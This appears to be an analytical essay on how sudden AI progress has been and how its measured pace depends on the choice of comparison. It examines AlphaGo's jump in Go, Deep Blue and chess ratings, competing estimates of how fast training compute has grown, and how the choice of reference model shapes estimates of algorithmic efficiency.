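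When AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the president of the British Go Association called it a "large, sudden jump in strength". People at DeepMind and elsewhere said that experts had expected to wait another decade or more. AI Impacts had put Go on its list of cases to study. Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* quotes the entry, which calls it particularly important to check whether Go programs' hardware-adjusted ratings had jumped. AI Impacts' published collection has no Go study, so the evidence comes from less systematic sources.

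Amateur Go players start at around 30 kyu and progress to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to about 7 dan. Professionals have a separate scale up to 9 dan. A weaker player can start with extra stones on the board as a handicap, and one amateur rank is worth roughly one stone. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* uses this to put decades of public games between humans and programs on one scale. At the end of 1997, three strong trainees from Taiwan, whom it treats as 6 dan, each gave the leading program Handtalk an 11-stone handicap. Handtalk won two of the three games, which places it somewhere near 6 kyu.

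Progress on this scale was uneven long before AlphaGo. From about 2000 to 2006, faster processors did little for Go programs because, unlike chess programs, they could not use extra computation to find better moves. That changed with Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by playing out many possible continuations. *Trends and Observations in Computer Go* describes it as the first method whose strength scaled with hardware. Late in 2014, programmers began adding deep neural networks to their Go programs.

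By early 2016, the effect was visible in programs other than AlphaGo. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, published the day before the match against Lee Sedol, Brundage (2016) points out that DeepMind's comparison with rival programs left out the newest ones. Facebook's darkfmcts3, the work of one or two people, had reached 5 dan on a popular Go server, two or three ranks higher than a few months earlier. An experimental version of the program Zen briefly reached 7 dan in January. AlphaGo was still stronger, but its newer rivals were also making part of the gain it had made over the older programs.

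A rough calculation with AI Impacts' formula shows that the size of AlphaGo's jump depends on which earlier program it is compared with. Go programs rose ten ranks in 18 years, from Handtalk's 6 kyu to darkfmcts3's 5 dan, or about 0.55 ranks a year. Lee Sedol was a 9-dan professional, which computer-go.info treats as equivalent to amateur 9 dan. If AlphaGo had reached that level when it beat him in March 2016, it was four ranks above darkfmcts3 and about seven years ahead of trend, or about three years ahead when measured from Zen's brief 7 dan.

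Neither figure is very reliable. Ranks from different servers and countries don't match, and beating a 9-dan professional only sets a minimum for AlphaGo's strength. All nine professional grades also span less than three stones on this scale, so a gain at the top looks small beside one lower down. The early record is poor as well. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, cites the programmer David Fotland's warning that early programs rarely played in human tournaments and so had no ratings.

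### Hardware, people and data

The programs also ran on very different machines. The Go programs at one event in November 2014 ran on laptops with two processor cores. Eleven months later, AlphaGo used 1,202 processors and 176 GPUs against Fan Hui.

DeepMind tested AlphaGo on machines of different sizes, and Brundage used the results to estimate how much of its strength came from hardware. The tests used Elo ratings, in which a player with a 200-point lead is expected to win about 76% of games and one with an 800-point lead about 99%. The smallest version of AlphaGo, with 48 processors and one GPU, was rated around 2200, which is amateur level. Extra hardware alone brought the largest version, with 1,920 processors and 280 GPUs, to well over 3000, which is professional level.

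Brundage estimates that the smallest version of AlphaGo was only slightly better than Crazy Stone and Zen, the leading programs of the previous years, and perhaps no better than the newest Zen. Crazy Stone ran on slightly fewer processors and no GPU, so most of AlphaGo's lead may disappear on comparable machines. Brundage also adjusts for effort and training data. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people working on AlphaGo, far more than any earlier Go program had, and the team gathered a large set of human games to train it.

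These adjustments can explain only part of AlphaGo's gain. Brundage himself notes that its neural networks played better without any tree search than every existing program did with it. That is hard to attribute to a larger cluster and suggests that the method had also improved a good deal.

Whether AlphaGo was early also depends on when the forecaster stopped collecting data. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in Go ratings and predicted that programs would overtake the best humans in 2015. By that forecast AlphaGo was slightly late. But progress slowed for a few years after the forecast, and Brundage thinks someone repeating it in early 2015 would probably have chosen a later date. Compared with the performance reported just before it, AlphaGo was perhaps a few years early.

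The ratings fit a trend break at least as well as an isolated jump. Several teams adopted neural networks from late 2014, their programs began to improve quickly, and the best-funded team made the largest gain. In October 2017 DeepMind released a version of AlphaGo that beat the one from that May in 89 games out of 100. That would be a gain of about 360 Elo points in five months, so rapid progress continued after the match that made AlphaGo famous.

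### Yudkowsky and Christiano on AlphaGo

The case matters to people who disagree about how suddenly AI will become powerful. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued over whether very capable AI would follow slightly less capable AI in small steps (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Yudkowsky expects an abrupt change, while Christiano expects a faster but continuous rise.

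Yudkowsky used AlphaGo to distinguish the technology in a system from the results it produces. He argued that AlphaGo contained little that was new, if one counts everything it shared with earlier systems, down to the matrix multiplication, yet it "broke trends on Go performance". People can always find technical precursors in hindsight, but AlphaGo's did not form a smooth line on a graph of playing strength. He concluded that an AI system with 95% of the ingredients of a transformative one need not have anything close to 95% of its effect.

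Christiano thought Yudkowsky was overestimating how big a jump AlphaGo had been, and told him so six days later in a conversation that they and Cotra published as a transcript. He also thought AlphaGo was weak evidence about AI in general, because so little money had gone into Go before DeepMind took it up. This follows from his broader view that progress is smooth where people are already working hard on the thing being measured. He wrote that features of a technology change rapidly all the time when nobody is trying to improve them, and almost nobody had been trying to improve playing strength at Go.

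Both positions are compatible with a large rise in the strength of the best available Go program in 2015 and 2016. They differ over whether to correct for hardware and effort. Judging whether DeepMind's algorithms were a leap requires comparing programs on equal hardware and with equal effort, which makes the jump smaller. That correction is inappropriate for judging whether the world can be surprised, because the Go community had to face the program that DeepMind actually built, with all its processors.

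Christiano's explanation also depends on the premise that economically important abilities will attract heavy investment well before AI becomes very capable at them. If that is true, AlphaGo is a poor guide to how those abilities will develop, but the history of Go is a fairly good guide for any important ability that receives little attention until a large company suddenly takes an interest.

How sudden progress looks also depends on who sees the data. A chart of every AlphaGo version that DeepMind tested internally would probably rise in many small steps, while outsiders saw a handful of published results and a large gap. With enough freedom to choose the metric, the group and the period, someone can usually find a smooth series after the event, so finding one is weak evidence that progress was gradual. Gaps in a sparse series are also weak evidence of a jump, since they appear whether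 or not the underlying progress was smooth.

### Deep Blue and the chess ratings

Chess has a much better record of progress than Go or ImageNet. The Swedish Chess Computer Association runs thousands of games between programs on standard hardware and publishes the programs' Elo ratings. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* (2020) examined the best rating at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018, treated the trend as linear, and found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate.

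In May 1997, in the middle of that period, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½, after losing to him by 4 to 2 the year before. It was the first computer to defeat a reigning champion in a match under standard tournament conditions, and the press covered it heavily. But a program that improves at a steady rate will also overtake the champion at some point, so the win doesn't by itself show a jump in progress. AI Impacts estimates that programs took about 49 years to go from human beginner to superhuman level in chess, and Grace estimates that they took more than 30 years in Go.

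The largest jump that AI Impacts found, of about four years, came in 2008 and is little known outside computer chess. Even that jump is partly an artefact, because the association moved some programs to a faster computer at the same time as a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Two other rating lists, which had not changed their hardware, also recorded large gains around then, so the new program probably accounts for some of the jump and the new computer for the rest.

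The rating list shows that ordinary chess programs improved steadily before and after 1997. It cannot show that Deep Blue was on trend, because it covers only programs on standard hardware and Deep Blue ran on specialised chess chips. A series that included supercomputers might well have a jump at Deep Blue, as the Go record does at AlphaGo.

Later experiments give an idea of how much of Deep Blue's achievement was due to hardware. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* reports that Stockfish 8, a chess program rated at about 3,400 on modern hardware, was still rated at about 3,000 when limited to the computing power of a 1997 home computer. It estimates that the program would fall to Kasparov's level on a processor that was already available in 1994. With better software, an ordinary computer could therefore have matched Kasparov three years before IBM's supercomputer beat him.

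## A few famous systems or many: the growth of training compute

AlphaGo and its successors used far more computation than most systems of their time, so they strongly affect estimates of how fast training compute has grown. For the years after AlexNet, three studies published between 2018 and 2022 estimated doubling times of 3.4 months, more than two years and about six months. The studies covered different periods and counted different systems.

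### OpenAI's fifteen systems

For OpenAI's 2018 study, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez picked relatively well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough information to estimate it. If a paper described its network in detail, they counted the additions and multiplications for one training example, then multiplied by the number of examples and the number of passes through the data. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their speed, the training time and an assumed utilization rate, usually 33%. For AlexNet, the first method gives 0.0054 petaflop/s-days, and the second, based on five to six days of training on two graphics processors, gives 0.0058.

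Some of the other estimates are rougher. The production version of Google's 2016 translation system used 100 to 1,000 times as much data as the research version, but in one pass instead of ten, so it should have needed 10 to 100 times the compute. Amodei and Hernandez multiplied the research version's compute by 32, the geometric mean of 10 and 100. The result could be off by a factor of about three, which matters little on a chart that covers a factor of 300,000.

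The 3.4-month doubling time reported in "AI and Compute" depends heavily on which systems are included. An appendix lists six noteworthy results that used only modest compute, and the trend leaves them out. One is the Transformer, from June 2017, which used 0.089 petaflop/s-days. AlphaGo Zero came out four months later and used about 20,000 times as much. Compute doubled every 3.3 months on average between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, but every 14 months between AlexNet and the Transformer. The omission makes sense in a study of the largest training runs, but the 3.4-month figure doesn't describe how fast the compute needed for important research grew.

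In 2019 Girish Sastry and colleagues extended OpenAI's chart back to 1959 with ten older results. They found that training compute doubled about every two years until 2012, roughly as fast as the number of transistors on a chip (Moore's law). They aimed only for the right order of magnitude for these older systems, which is accurate enough to measure a trend over 53 years, or about 26 doublings. If the estimate for the first or last system were wrong by a factor of ten, the average doubling time would still be between 21 and 27 months.

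### GPT-3 and the 3.4-month trend

In 2018, OpenAI warned against being confident that the trend would soon end. GPT-3 appeared in May 2020, 31 months after AlphaGo Zero. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, it would have doubled 9.1 times in that period, and the largest model of 2020 would have used about 550 times as much as AlphaGo Zero. By the estimate mentioned earlier, GPT-3 used 1.5 times as much, which corresponds to a doubling time of 53 months.

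That estimate comes from *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (Lyzhov, 2021), which added seven newer models to OpenAI's chart. It found that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. A model on the old trend line would have needed roughly 100 times GPT-3's compute and cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. This shortfall is smaller than the 370-fold shortfall implied by starting from AlphaGo Zero, probably because Lyzhov compared GPT-3 with the trend line and AlphaGo Zero was itself a record.

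Changing the last system on the chart changes the growth rate considerably. Lohn and Musser (2022) estimate in *AI and Compute* that one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times the compute of AlexNet, the 2012 model that popularised deep learning. OpenAI found that compute had already grown 300,000-fold by October 2017, so the next two and a half years added about one doubling. From AlexNet to GPT-3, the doubling time averages 4.8 months.

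The test gives quite a different result with newer data. A more recent Epoch AI list of notable models puts AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP and GPT-3 at 3.1 × 10^23. That is a ratio of about 480, so compute doubled every 3.5 months between the two, almost exactly as OpenAI's trend would have predicted. OpenAI's own figures imply about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP for AlphaGo Zero, more than 200 times the new estimate. Epoch AI gives no reason for the change. It may have stopped counting the games that AlphaGo Zero played against itself to generate training data, which took up most of the system's compute.

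Even so, the slowdown remains. On the same list, Google's translation system holds the record from September 2016, with 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP. Over almost three years, the record then rises by only a third, to 8.7 × 10^21. Doubling every 3.4 months, it would have grown about 1,500-fold in three years. Between September 2019 and GPT-3's release the following May, the record jumps 36-fold. In the revised figures, the pause comes about a year earlier and ends sooner. It also now depends on the translation system, whose compute is one of the least certain numbers in the early data. If the right multiplier for that system was 10 and not 32, the record grew about fourfold during the pause, which is still far below the trend.

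### The same years with twice as many systems

Sevilla and colleagues had data on 31 systems from the period between AlexNet and AlphaZero, so they could check whether OpenAI's result came from using so few systems. The table gives their doubling times for that period, for the years after it and for both together, with the number of systems in brackets. They call systems "large-scale" if they used exceptional amounts of compute for their time, and "regular-scale" otherwise.

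| Period | All systems | Regular-scale | Large-scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | 3.7 months (31) | 4.5 months (24) | 3.0 months (7, from September 2015) |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | 4.5 months (62) | 4.2 months (47) | 8.7 months (15) |
| September 2012 to February 2022 | 5.7 months (93) | 5.7 months (72) | 10.7 months (19, from September 2015) |

(The counts for the two shorter periods do not quite add up to those for the whole, in the paper either.)

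With twice as many systems as OpenAI's fifteen, over nearly the same years, the estimated doubling time is 3.7 months (95% interval 2.8 to 6.2). This is almost the same as OpenAI's estimate, so the small sample was not the main problem. According to Sevilla and colleagues, either the longer period or the separation of large-scale models is enough to explain why their headline figure shows slower growth. The longer period clearly is enough, since it raises the estimate for all systems from 3.7 months to 5.7. Separating the large-scale models within OpenAI's period only raises it to 4.5 months, about halfway between the two studies' estimates, and the interval of 3.2 to 7.8 months includes both.

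In the table, compute doubled every 3.7 months in the first period and every 4.5 months in the second, but every 5.7 months over the whole period, which is slower than either. This can happen because the two trend lines do not meet. The line for the earlier years ends at about 10^21 FLOP in December 2017, while the line for the later years starts at about 5 × 10^19, one-twentieth as much. A single line through all the points has to be flatter than both to allow for the drop.

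The drop probably has more to do with the sample than with the field. Sevilla and colleagues had twice as many systems for the later period, which was a year shorter, and selected those from 2020 onward by a looser rule, so the later sample could well include more ordinary systems. Removing the large-scale models reduces the drop to about fivefold. The six-month doubling time is therefore an average over a decade in which the mix of systems changed, and it fits neither half very well.

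### The Large-Scale Era

The paper's main results are doubling times of 5.7 months for 72 regular-scale systems since 2010 and 9.9 months for 16 large-scale systems since September 2015. The second group starts with AlphaGo, at roughly 100 times the compute of regular systems. Sevilla and colleagues call the years since then the Large-Scale Era. They suggest that OpenAI found such fast growth because it fitted one line to both groups, and the large-scale systems, which appear near the end of the chart, made the line steeper.

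To assign systems to a group, they used a Z-score:

z = (log C − m) / s

A system counts as large-scale if the logarithm of its training compute is at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for systems published at about the same time, which means within 1.5 years in the paper's text but within two years in one of its tables. For example, if those systems had a geometric average of 10^20 FLOP and a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude, the cut-off would be about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, or 14 times the average.

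The team set the threshold of 0.76 to match systems they had already picked by eye. They thought 13 systems, including OpenAI Five, DALL-E and Megatron-LM, could reasonably belong to either group, so they also tried lower thresholds. The third column below, added here, gives the share of systems that would exceed each threshold if log C followed a single bell curve.

| Threshold | Large-scale systems, of 83 | Share expected from one bell curve | Doubling time, large-scale | Doubling time, regular-scale |
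|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 20 (24%) | 22% | 10.3 months | 6.0 months |
| 0.60 | 26 (31%) | 27% | 10.7 months | 6.0 months |
| 0.54 | 32 (39%) | 29% | 11.6 months | 6.7 months |

The doubling time for large-scale systems changes little between thresholds, especially compared with its 95% interval of 7.6 to 21.9 months at the first threshold. The finding that the biggest systems grew more slowly from 2016 to 2022 does not depend on the exact threshold. But some systems will always exceed a threshold of this kind, even if all systems belong to a single population. At 0.76, about as many systems exceed it as one bell curve would produce, so the group's existence is not evidence of two populations.

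The starting date has a similar weakness, because the team looked for large-scale systems only from about AlphaGo's time onward. Epoch AI's later list includes SNM-skip, a language model from December 2014 with an estimated training compute of 3.0 × 10^20 FLOP. The first AlphaGo came ten months later, with an estimated 3.8 × 10^20 FLOP. If those estimates are right, AlphaGo wasn't the first system to use so much more compute than its contemporaries.

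### Two trends, or one that slowed?

Sevilla and colleagues considered whether their data showed one trend or two, and preferred two. Their best argument is that large companies had apparently decided to spend far more on a few flagship projects than earlier budgets would have suggested, while everyone else carried on as before. Outside estimates put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at $35 million, that of the StarCraft program AlphaStar at $12 million and that of GPT-3 at $4.6 million. The compute of regular-scale systems grew at a similar pace before and after 2016, which fits this account. A single trend had also failed to predict what happened after 2017.

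The large-scale systems do not follow one steady trend either. Their compute doubled every 3.0 months up to the end of 2017 and every 8.7 months afterwards, and the 95% intervals (2.1 to 3.5 months and 5.4 to 14.6) do not overlap. The comparison is fragile because the earlier group has only seven systems, at least three of which are versions of AlphaGo or its direct successors. Even so, putting the largest systems in a separate category does not explain why the growth in their compute slowed.

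Others have treated the growth in training compute as one trend that slowed. *Summary of Scaling AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes compute for the largest models as growing steeply through most of the 2010s and more slowly at the start of the 2020s. The full report, *Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023), used Epoch AI's data but counted only models close to the previous compute record. A line with a bend around 2017 fitted those models much better than a straight line.

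Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* (2024) offers a possible reason for the slowdown. Until about 2018, machine learning experiments were small compared with the hardware already available, so developers could increase compute very quickly by using more of that hardware. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which took longer to obtain. Epoch AI says it is not confident in this explanation. One advantage of the explanation is that it doesn't require dividing the systems into separate populations.

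GPT-4 came out after the 2022 paper, so it can be used to test all three growth rates. It appeared 33.5 months after GPT-3, and Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Predicted compute for GPT-4 | Compared with the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | OpenAI, 2018 | 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP | 14 times too high |
| 5.7 months | Regular-scale systems, 2022 | 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP | About 10% too low |
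| 9.9 months | Large-scale systems, 2022 | 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP | More than 6 times too low |

The growth rate for regular-scale systems predicts the increase in training compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4 far better than the rate for large-scale systems does, even though both models are large-scale. One pair of models is not enough to show which rate is more reliable, and a close match from a single starting point is partly luck. Still, a forecast of slower growth among the largest systems, based on the Large-Scale Era trend, would have been wrong within 13 months.

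### Compute records with and without AlphaGo

Using only models that set a compute record avoids the need for a Z-score, but it gives a few systems even more influence. Sevilla and colleagues found seven such records between 2016 and 2022, with a doubling time of 8.5 months. When they left out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two 2017 versions of AlphaGo, the doubling time fell to 7.5 months. The number of records rose to nine because several later models that had not beaten AlphaGo's record now counted.

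The difference between 8.5 and 7.5 months is small compared with the uncertainty. With the AlphaGo systems included, the 95% interval runs from 2.3 to 19.3 months. The paper's text gives the doubling time with AlphaGo included as one year, which makes the effect look larger, but the table lists 8.5 months. Other numbers in the table support the shorter figure. The fitted line rises 250-fold in about six years, from 4 × 10^21 to 10^24 FLOP, while annual doubling would give only 64-fold growth.

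One can argue for leaving out the AlphaGo systems. Sevilla and colleagues found fairly steady compute growth in vision and language systems but no consistent trend among programs that play games. Their central estimate for games was a doubling every 4.5 months, with an interval so wide that it included falling compute. Game programs also use much of their compute to produce their own data, which makes them hard to compare with a language model trained on existing text. However, removing AlphaGo Zero after seeing the chart makes the trend look steadier than it was, so it is better to report the trend with and without it.

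### Ten models at a time

By 2024, Epoch AI had compute estimates for 333 notable models released since 2010, up from 98 in the 2022 paper. It also stopped using the Z-score to define the frontier and switched to the ten largest models at any time, because this rule is less sensitive to outliers. On the same data, Epoch AI found growth of 5.3 times a year under the top-ten rule and 3.7 times a year under the old one.

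The next table collects the main results and converts yearly growth into doubling times.

| Sample | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1 times | 5.9 months |
| Top ten by compute | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3 times | 5.0 months |
| Top ten, without AlphaGo Master and Zero | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2 times | 5.8 months |
| Top ten, with them | 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3 times | 7.0 months |
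| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5 times | 3.7 months |
| Top ten language models | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0 times | 5.2 months |
| OpenAI's flagship GPT models | Five models | 10.9 times | 3.5 months |

Epoch AI summarised the growth in training compute as four to five times a year. The number of models counted as the top hardly affects the estimate, since any number from five to twenty gives growth of between 5.2 and 5.4 times a year since 2010. The choice of sample has more effect on whether growth appears to have slowed. Epoch AI found no reliable change of pace among all notable models, but strong evidence of a slowdown around 2018 among the top ten, even without the two AlphaGo systems.

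The two AlphaGo systems came out in 2017, but they affect the estimated growth rate after 2018 because Epoch AI fitted two straight lines that had to meet at the break. Very large systems just before the break raise the meeting point, which makes the second line less steep. When Epoch AI allowed the lines to jump at the break, it estimated growth after 2018 at about 4.4 times a year with the AlphaGo systems included.

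Selecting only language models changes the trend in a different way. They started with far less training compute than the largest game and vision systems and caught up around 2020, roughly when GPT-3 appeared. Their compute grew by a factor of 9.5 a year, partly because they were catching up. Once they were the largest systems in the field, growth slowed to a factor of about five a year.

The effect is even stronger in the GPT series. OpenAI's flagship models alone give almost exactly the doubling time of 2018, though the 90% interval for annual growth runs from 4.0 to 62.6 times. This average is misleading because growth slowed between generations, according to Epoch AI's estimates for the individual models. GPT-2 used about 100 times as much compute as GPT-1, GPT-3 about 160 times as much as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. The gaps between releases grew from 8 months to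 15 and then 34, so the doubling time rose from 1.3 months to 2.1 and then 5.5. Charts of the named generations make growth look regular because the increases from one model to the next are similar in size.

Epoch AI also checked whether someone could have predicted the growth in training compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4 using only data from before GPT-3. Compute had been growing by a factor of 3.2 a year for notable models and 6.9 for frontier models. Applied to GPT-3, these rates predict between 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4. This range includes the estimate of GPT-4's actual compute but spans almost a factor of nine. The choice between notable and frontier models mattered much more in 2020 than four years later, when the two samples gave growth factors of 4.1 and 5.3 a year.

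### The current estimate

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of five a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The estimate uses the top five models at any time and has a 90% interval of four to six. For all notable models since 2010, Epoch AI reports a factor of 4.4 a year in its headline and 4.7 in its table of results, based on 428 models.

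These numbers agree well, but they still depend on which system comes first. From GPT-3 to xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, compute rose about 1,600-fold in 61 months, or 4.2 times a year. Epoch AI's trend line has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020. The line starts lower because GPT-3 used an unusual amount of compute for its time. Most of the largest language models of the preceding months had used between 10^22 and 4 × 10^22 FLOP. A chart that starts with GPT-3 therefore shows slower growth than one that starts with more typical large models of the time.

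Researchers can also estimate growth from hardware, without choosing a list of models. *Slowdown After 2028* compares the roughly 24,000 chips that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with a data centre in Abilene, Texas, due to have 400,000 to 500,000 newer chips in 2026. The data centre would have about 160 times the total computing power, which amounts to growth of 3.55 times a year. This method still requires choosing which clusters to compare, in this case two unusually large ones, and it leaves out the length of training runs. Epoch AI found that runs among the top ten models had been getting about 1.5 times longer each year since 2018, so it isn't surprising that the hardware figure is lower.

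The most recent part of the trend is the hardest to check, because the leading companies now publish so little about their largest models. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, although growth of five times a year would imply a run of 2.5 × 10^27 by July 2026. The gap could be the start of another pause like the one before GPT-3, or a company may already have done a bigger run that outsiders cannot estimate.

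## The reference model behind estimates of algorithmic progress

Besides using more training compute, developers make progress by improving network designs, training methods and data so that the same performance takes less compute. Researchers usually call this algorithmic progress, and they measure it by the fall in the compute needed to match an earlier model, called the baseline or reference model. If a reference model took 10^22 FLOP to train in 2020 and a method from 2022 matches it with 10^21, efficiency has risen tenfold in two years, or by a factor of about 3.2 per year.

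The choice of baseline matters when an improvement saves a larger proportion of compute at some scales than at others. Suppose a field makes one innovation in four years. It cuts the compute needed for a 10^18 FLOP model by a factor of 4, and that factor doubles with every tenfold increase in the baseline's compute.

| Baseline, trained by the old method | Compute the new method needs | Saving | Gain per year | Doubling time |
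|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^17 FLOP | 4 times | 1.4 times | 24 months |
| 10^22 FLOP | 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP | 64 times | 2.8 times | 8 months |

Both rates correctly describe the same innovation. If developers keep building larger models without any further innovation, the saving over the old method keeps growing, but there is no progress relative to a baseline that already uses the new method.

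### AlexNet as the baseline

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, used AlexNet as their baseline. They trained their own copy, which reached a top-5 accuracy of 79.1% on ImageNet, somewhat below the original 2012 contest entry. Then they trained newer image classifiers, mostly from public code, and measured the compute each needed to match that accuracy. The minimum compute required fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, so efficiency doubled about every 16 months. Moore's law would have made hardware 11 times as efficient over the same period.

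EfficientNet-b0, the most efficient classifier, used half as much compute as AlexNet for each pass through the training images and matched its accuracy after about four passes instead of 90, a 44-fold gain overall. Because so much of the gain came from needing fewer passes, the result is sensitive to how both models were trained. AlexNet had reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 passes, and if its creators had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also made the newer models' learning rates decrease more smoothly, which often raised measured efficiency by a factor of two to four without meaningfully changing final accuracy.

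When Hernandez and Brown required newer models to match ResNet-50, which scored 92.9%, instead of the weaker AlexNet, efficiency rose at about the same rate. For image classifiers in those years, the choice of baseline may not have mattered much.

"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" estimates that the "effective" compute of the largest experiments grew 7.5 million times between 2012 and 2018, by multiplying OpenAI's 300,000-fold growth in actual compute by a 25-fold gain in efficiency. This applies an efficiency gain measured on a small image classifier to training runs up to 300,000 times larger, including one for a Go program.

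### Language models and a fitted curve

The most widely used estimate for language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 200 published results from 2012 to 2023 on WikiText and Penn Treebank, two standard collections of text used to test how well a model predicts the next word. They then fitted scaling laws to these results, which are formulas that relate prediction error to model size and the amount of training data, and added terms for algorithmic progress over time. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every 8 months (95% interval 5 to 14 months). This is a 2.8-fold fall per year (1.8 to 5.3), which people usually round to threefold. Growth in compute still contributed more to the improvement than better algorithms did.

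This method has no single baseline model. The formula assumes that efficiency depends only on the date, so the same rate applies to small and large models, and all laboratories have equally good methods in any given year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), by the study's first author, Anson Ho, calls the assumption about laboratories clearly false. It accepts Parker Whitfill's argument that this bias could make the estimate too high or too low, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. With updated data, the interval also widened, to between 1.5 and 64 times a year.

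### From LSTMs to Transformers

By one calculation, the 2024 estimate implies that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the innovations responsible for this gain.

The first experiments were ablations, in which researchers replace one component at a time with an older version and measure how much more compute training needs. On a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, tiny by current standards, most changes saved little compute. The largest saving, a factor of 1.87, came from moving a step that keeps the network's internal values in a stable range. A newer optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, saved a factor of 1.67. A newer way to represent word order saved a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function 1.17.

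The savings also overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading design for language models before 2017. Multiplying the individual savings, including the one from the LSTM to an early Transformer, gives a predicted saving of 21.7 times, but the measured saving was 7.9 times.

Next they trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformer and 20.5 million for the LSTM, and fitted a curve to the best results:

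L − 1.9 = A × C^(−a)

L is the prediction error, C is the training compute, and 1.9 is the estimated error that even a perfect model would make, because text is never fully predictable. The exponent a was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer's error falls faster as compute grows. An early-style Transformer, without the later components, had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one. The Transformer's compute saving over the LSTM therefore grew from 7.9-fold at a high level of error to 29-fold at a lower one, and the curves imply a saving of about 77-fold at 2017 levels of compute. Earlier estimates are similar, and Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives 10 to 50 times at large scale. By contrast, multi-query attention, a later change to the Transformer, saved no training compute.

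The other scale-dependent change was a new rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more text. Under Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 rule, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.4 times larger and use 1.9 times as much text. Under the 2022 "Chinchilla" rule, both would increase by a factor of about 3.2. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the compute saved by the new rule from the Chinchilla formula and did not test it. They also assumed that developers had followed the first rule and then the second, although for many models only the developers know which rule they used.

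The savings come to a factor of about 3,360 when extrapolated to 2023. Because individual savings multiply, the table gives each one's share of the logarithm of that factor.

| Change | Saving at 2023 compute | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6 times | 12% |

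"2023 compute" here means 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the level of a typical notable model. GPT-4 used about 1,600 times as much, and on these curves its saving over an LSTM would be far larger. The estimate therefore depends on whether the reference is a typical notable model or a frontier model, as well as on the baseline.

Gundlach and colleagues show the effect of the baseline with a single series of modern Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. All of them use mixture-of-experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each word. The models' efficiency grows 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but does not grow when measured against ordinary Transformers, because they are always twice as efficient as those.

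### How firm is the LSTM result?

The experiments stopped several orders of magnitude short of 10^22 FLOP, so small errors in the exponents greatly change the estimate at that scale. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% narrower or wider, with the curves fixed to the measured results at 10^16 FLOP, the total saving would range from 485 to 35,860 times. The Transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for most of the saving in every case Gundlach and colleagues tried. Better-tuned LSTMs might also narrow the gap, since researchers have spent years learning to scale Transformers and hardly any time scaling LSTMs.

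The paper's first version extrapolated to 2025 and gave a larger total, about 21,400 times. The later end date explains only part of the difference, because two more years of growth at 63% a year would raise the revised figure to about 8,900 times.

*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, used the first version to separate the effect of new ideas from that of larger scale. With compute growing as it did, efficiency rose 21,400-fold. If compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, efficiency would have risen only 155-fold, nearly all of it from the move to Transformers. Forethought gives doubling times of about 7 and 13 months respectively, which fit a period of eight years starting in 2017. Epoch AI takes a nearly identical total gain from the same version but reports growth of 2.23 times a year, a doubling time of more than 10 months,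 which implies a period of about twelve years. Either 2012 or 2017 is a reasonable starting date, because LSTMs were available in 2012 and Transformers in 2017.

Forethought also doubts that mixture-of-experts saves the same factor of two at every scale. It cites one paper that found a sevenfold saving at 10^22 FLOP and another that found a 20-fold saving at 10^20 FLOP, and in both the saving grew with compute. If these papers are right, the growth rate measured against ordinary Transformers is above zero. But that growth would still come from building larger models with a known design, which supports the main argument of Gundlach and colleagues.

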